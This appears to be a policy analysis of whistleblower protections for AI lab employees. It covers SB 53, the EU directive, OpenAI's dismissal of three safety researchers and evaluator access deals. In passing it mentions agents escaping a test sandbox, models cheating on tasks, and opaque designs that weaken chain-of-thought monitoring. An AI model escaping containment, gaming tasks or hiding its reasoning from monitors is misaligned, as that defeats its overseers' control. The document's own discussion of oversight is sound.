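Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that her revised outline, published on 19 November, would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well. SB 53's protections would have a good chance of surviving that version. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

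Both sides have a reasonable argument. Under one national rule, an engineer would not need to know whether her state's law protected contractors or reports to a senator. But if Congress set a weak rule and blocked stronger state laws, she would have less protection than she would in New York today. A federal minimum would avoid this, though companies would still have to comply with different state laws.

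### Europe before and after August 2026

The engineer would also have had weak protection that June in a European Union country whose law provided only the minimum required by the EU's whistleblower directive. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, and it began to protect reports about the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, only on 2 August 2026. Before then, she would have needed to show that the sandbox also raised an issue in another listed area, such as product safety or data protection. But member states may protect more than the directive requires. French law also covers reports of a threat or harm to the general interest, even if nobody has broken a law, so an engineer in Paris could already have had a claim.

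Since August the directive has given the engineer and the contractor broader protection than most Americans have. They can report to the company or go straight to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The directive also covers shareholders, trainees, job applicants and relatives who could face retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that SB 53 leaves out relatives, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

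If the company dismisses her after the report, it must prove it did so for another reason. Member states must also provide interim relief and full compensation. They have been slow to implement the directive, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Germany, for the delay.

The directive still protects the engineer only if she reports a breach, not merely a danger. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a sandbox that cannot hold a model looks like a failure to do so. However, the act does not apply to testing and development before a model goes on the market, and her company would say that this exception covers the July test. She could answer that the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule and breaches that are very likely to happen. She needs only reasonable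 grounds to believe she is right, but no court seems to have settled the point.

Europe also protects some public disclosures, which no American law in the table does for a private employee. An employee may go public if an authority has failed to act, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success in the circumstances, for example because the authority might be colluding with the company. This comes close to what Gitau and colleagues want for the United States, but it is narrower because distrust of the company's own channel is not enough.

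The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous, encrypted reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions, so the engineer could explain what she saw without giving her name. For more than eight months, though, the office accepted reports about the AI Act that the directive did not yet protect, and many of the people who made them had no protection except anonymity.

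An American can also use the tool, but doing so would be risky. The directive protects people through the employment laws of European countries, which would rarely help someone fired in San Francisco. SB 53 also doesn't cover reports made to a foreign authority about catastrophic risk.

### Whether the recipient could stop the test

Even the best of these laws would protect the engineer's job but would not stop the July test. Whether the test is stopped depends on who reads her letter and what they can do about it.

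California's attorney general has investigators and can go to court. LawAI objected in early 2026 that the office had no clear mandate to act when nobody had broken a law. The attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and asked for abatement, a remedy for public nuisances. The lawsuit suggests that older, general laws may give the state more power than LawAI feared, at least after something has gone wrong. But it came four months after the breach. To stop a test in July, the state would have had to understand a technical warning, gather evidence and persuade a judge within weeks, before anyone had suffered harm.

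The Office of Emergency Services is little better placed to act. It receives the companies' incident reports, but LawAI found no clear power for it to make a company change its behaviour. LawAI urges both offices to get specialist help and work together. Otherwise, one office could have a company's reassuring summary of its risks without knowing that the other had a letter contradicting it.

An engineer can write to a "federal authority", but LawAI found none with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The FRONTIER Act would change this more than any whistleblower bill. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that refused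 to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

Grassley's bill and the FRONTIER Act would therefore work much better together. Grassley's bill would make it safe for the engineer to warn an official, who might otherwise never hear from her, and the FRONTIER Act would give that official the power to stop the test.

Europe has combined the two since August. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but these include lawyers, policy officials and people who promote the use of AI, and only some could judge a sandbox log. The models and most of their developers are in the United States, so officials would have to examine them from a distance.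 The exception for testing before release might also put this case outside their powers.

AI companies have no resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, so an official who receives the engineer's letter will depend heavily on the evidence she sends with it. The most useful evidence may also be what her company most wants to keep secret.

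## Can employees report outside without exposing secrets?

An engineer can usually warn an official that traffic is escaping a sandbox without revealing her company's most valuable secrets. She has to say when the traffic left, which safeguards were on, who read the log and what they decided. None of this requires disclosing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its architecture (the design of the network that uses them).

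Leaving secrets out of a report is much harder when the danger is itself a secret. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff discussed new architectures that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. An employee who thinks such a design is dangerous can hardly explain why without describing it.

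AI companies have good reasons to guard technical information. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying for its training, and can try to remove its safeguards. A detailed account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help an attacker. Keeping a design secret may even make the industry safer, since a rival that hears about a powerful but opaque technique may copy it.

But a company that treats everything as confidential also decides what outsiders learn about its mistakes. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone now make that decision. This is about right for incidents that leave no trace outside the company, but slightly too strong as a general claim, because outsiders exposed both the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki before OpenAI did.

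### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak argued that companies should keep the chain of thought readable. In 2025 they led a paper on the subject, with co-authors including Jasmine Wang and leaders from four large AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reports that in the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni shared it on OpenAI's internal Slack, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

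Korbak dealt with Greenblatt because OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access. He says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

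On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

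They say they were given different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI cited a breach of trust because he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Balesni says he was speaking to outside safety organisations more than the company liked, according to Koch and his co-authors. Wang says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she was given access to the account for recruiting, asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, and told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

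Korbak and the two other dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information and said the story had undermined their own work on limits for opaque designs. They said OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside contacts during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

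| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What outsiders know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did they work with outside safety researchers? | Yes, but they handled information outside company procedures | Korbak and Balesni did, as part of their jobs | The contacts are undisputed, their propriety is not |
| Did they use disappearing messages on Signal? | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason | Some did, and Korbak calls it basic security practice | Undisputed |
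| Did they give outsiders confidential information? | They mishandled sensitive information | Never | Disputed, and OpenAI has published no evidence |
| Did they leak to The Information? | It suspected them, but its statement of 9 October does not accuse them of this | No, and Greenblatt denies it too | Unknown |
| What did Wang do wrong? | It had no problem with her access to the email itself | She opened one message by accident and reported it | Unknown |
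| Did their views on safety play a part? | No | Yes | Disputed |

Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't check what they contained and the researchers can't use them to show that they gave nothing away. A company looking for a leak has some reason to be suspicious when it finds chats set to disappear, but many people use the setting for ordinary privacy.

OpenAI's case against Wang is the hardest to understand. If she was allowed into the account, the breach must be something she read or did afterwards, and OpenAI has not said what. The letter mentions rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared. The three say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they couldn't respond to it.

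Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that after the dismissals former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang warned on X that anyone who did either "could be next, without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. This evidence comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, so it can't show how widespread the fear is. But an employee who didn't know which rule her colleagues had broken would understandably be cautious.

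On the day the news broke, Representative Casar said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reports. In their letter of 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. According to Constantin, they also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Altman could hardly agree without exceptions, because an employee could describe almost anything about a model as safety information.

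### Why the law may not protect a conversation with an evaluator

Whistleblower laws usually list who may receive a protected report. The lists in California's SB 53 and Senator Grassley's bill do not include METR, a private non-profit. An employee who tells METR about a dangerous test may therefore have less protection than one who tells an official with no technical training.

The three researchers could have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. As safety researchers, they are probably covered employees under SB 53, and they say they warned colleagues about designs that would make models harder to control. If they told the right people and had reasonable cause to believe the designs posed a catastrophic risk, those warnings could be protected disclosures. OpenAI could still win by proving it would have dismissed them anyway, for instance over a serious breach of its information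 rules.

Legislators could add to the list any evaluator that has a written agreement with the company. Such an evaluator has usually already promised to keep secrets, so a report to it would be much less risky for the company than a report to a newspaper. A company might respond by signing fewer agreements, unless the law also required it to have an evaluator.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

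OpenAI's 2024 dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner was also about a document an employee had shown to outside researchers. Aschenbrenner, who had warned the board about foreign spies, gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming paper on the safety and security measures future AI would require. He had removed what he considered sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he said was normal practice at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

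Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI had told him that it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of his memo to the board. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation, and stresses that this is only one side of the story. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

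Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say that they removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it, and that OpenAI approved of such exchanges at the time. They may be right, or they may have misjudged what was sensitive, because an author who knows a project well can miss what a competitor would learn from a date or a budget. In both cases, OpenAI and the employee argued about the rule after the document had been shared. A second reader with the authority to clear documents within a day or two could have prevented much of the dispute.

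### Lawful ways to hand over a secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets employees disclose trade secrets to a government official or a lawyer without liability under federal or state trade secret law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). They must do so in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include a secret in a court filing if they file it under seal, which keeps it from the public.

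Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that leaves it out can still sue an employee who takes secrets, but can't recover double damages or legal fees under the act.

The immunity does not cover a conversation with a journalist or METR, and it doesn't excuse an employee who breaks into files she has no right to open. It also requires a suspected violation of law, whereas SB 53 protects some reports of lawful dangers as well. An engineer who sends the attorney general a secret design because she fears a catastrophe might have a claim if her company fires her, but no clear immunity if it sues her for disclosing the secret. She can reduce this risk by identifying a law the company may be breaking, such as SB 53's requirement to follow its own published safety framework.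 Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to reports of a substantial and specific danger.

An employee may also have to establish the immunity in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. He said he wanted to expose wrongdoing, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet have the facts about his purpose. The engineer would therefore be safer taking only the pages that support her report and writing down why she needs each one.

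The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which whistleblowers invoked against OpenAI's agreements in 2024, forbids companies to impede reports to the commission. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of no one the warning had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. But the rule covers only reports about securities violations, so it does not give the engineer a right to send her sandbox logs to an AI regulator.

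A lawyer is often the safest person to tell first. An employee's conversations with her own lawyer are normally confidential. Before handing anything over, the lawyer can work out which authority has the power to act, remove details that identify her, and ask the authority how it will protect the secret. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through lawyers. The employee needs her own lawyer because the company's legal department represents the company, which may use what she says against her.

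Even a private lawyer can't receive classified information without a security clearance and a need to know it. An AI company employee who works on a secret government project must use a channel with cleared staff, such as the inspector general of the agency that runs it. For urgent concerns about intelligence work, a 1998 law gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible, then gives the agency head seven more days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. This system has problems, such as officials who may delay or obstruct a report, but it shows that a government can allow reports about its most dangerous secrets without making those secrets public.

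Sometimes an employee first needs to know whether her concern is reasonable. AIWI's Third Opinion service helps AI insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask, "If a model in a closed test made connections that the firewall should have blocked, would you expect the test to stop?" An expert could answer without knowing which company she worked for. The advice would depend on the quality of her description, and the expert could not stop the test.

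Psst, a non-profit co-founded by Amber Scorah, lets technology workers leave information in an encrypted "digital safe" and can put them in touch with lawyers. It aims to connect people who have seen the same problem, so that no one has to come forward alone. An employee should still get legal advice before depositing secrets there, because an advisory service is not a government official.

### What evaluators with "employee-like access" may see

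In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Until then the companies had kept tighter control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

The promises did not settle who would control the reports. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October and feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not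 to approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. A week later, OpenAI said it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for further assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but not with Redwood. All four organisations study how AI models behave or how they work internally. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes some of the terms of these agreements.

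| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data and records for an agreed question, without Slack |
| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material outside the agreed scope |
| Control of reports | No veto over findings. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
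| Talking to staff | Anthropic says staff should share information, except in listed categories such as architecture | Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved staff |

Anthropic's terms are better for an employee with a concern. If the engineer worked there, she could tell METR about the sandbox log without guessing whether she was allowed to discuss it. She would still want to know whether her manager would hear about the conversation. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, but a private interview protects her only if the company also agrees not to ask what she said.

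At OpenAI, she would find it much harder to reach Apollo in confidence. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company would then learn that she had approached them, perhaps before they knew what she wanted to say. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but this helps only if they already know whom to ask for. Nuclear workers, by contrast, can talk to a resident inspector without their employer's approval.

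Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction is sensible because an employee may be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly, but outsiders would then know that a claim existed without knowing what it was.

Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. OpenAI responds that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It did not, but METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether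 OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Keeping back the architecture is easy to defend commercially, but it affects exactly the subject that Balesni and Korbak were worried about. How much risk evaluators would add depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose that 500 employees know a design and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance of at least one leak is then

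1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

If six evaluators who are as reliable as employees learn the design, the chance of a leak rises by less than half a percentage point. If each evaluator is ten times as likely to leak as an employee, it rises to about 43%. A company could cut the number of evaluators who see the design by half or more and accept most of the remaining risk. It might object that evaluators who work with its competitors would do more damage than an employee who talks to a reporter. The added risk would also be larger for a small team with a closely held secret.

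Evaluators can test whether a new model is harder to oversee without seeing its design. They could give an old model and the new one the same tasks, including some where cheating is an easy way to succeed, and measure how often a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches the cheating. If the monitor caught 90% of the cheating by the old model and 50% by the new one, the public could learn that oversight had become worse without learning how the new model worked. OpenAI has published tests of this general kind. Such tests could not find problems in a design that had not yet been built, when an objection would be easiest to act on.

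### What would settle the dispute

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful answer would be a written list that sorts information by how dangerous it is to share. Staff should always be free to tell a contracted evaluator that an incident occurred, which safeguards were on, what a safety test found and how management responded. They should never hand over weights, passwords or customers' data. Model architecture and attack methods that work fall in between, and a few evaluators could see them on the company's own computers.

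The list should also include the approved messaging apps and the rule on disappearing messages. It should include a contact for doubtful cases, a deadline for that person's answer, and protection for anyone who follows the answer in good faith. If OpenAI had such a list when Korbak was talking to METR, it could show the relevant line to an independent reviewer. If it had no such list, its claim that he broke "clear policies" would be much weaker.

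OpenAI and the three researchers could jointly choose a reviewer to determine what happened in September, since a list written now can't settle that. The reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, would see the confidential evidence and publish the conclusions without the secrets. The reviewer would need the policies as they stood at the time, the results of the phone inspections and an explanation of what OpenAI means by a breach "beyond" the letter. OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private should not be an obstacle if all three researchers consent.

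How OpenAI treated other employees might be the most telling evidence. The dismissed researchers' explanation becomes more plausible if colleagues who never criticised the company also used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs. OpenAI's becomes more plausible if it had dismissed people for the same conduct before, or if the three had sent out something that no one else would have sent. The reviewer should also ask who first proposed the dismissals and whether that person had been arguing with the three about METR's access or the new designs.

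OpenAI does not have to agree to such a review. A lawsuit could force it to produce much of the same evidence, and courts can keep trade secrets under seal while they hear a case. Congressional committees could also subpoena the evidence once Democrats take control of them in January.
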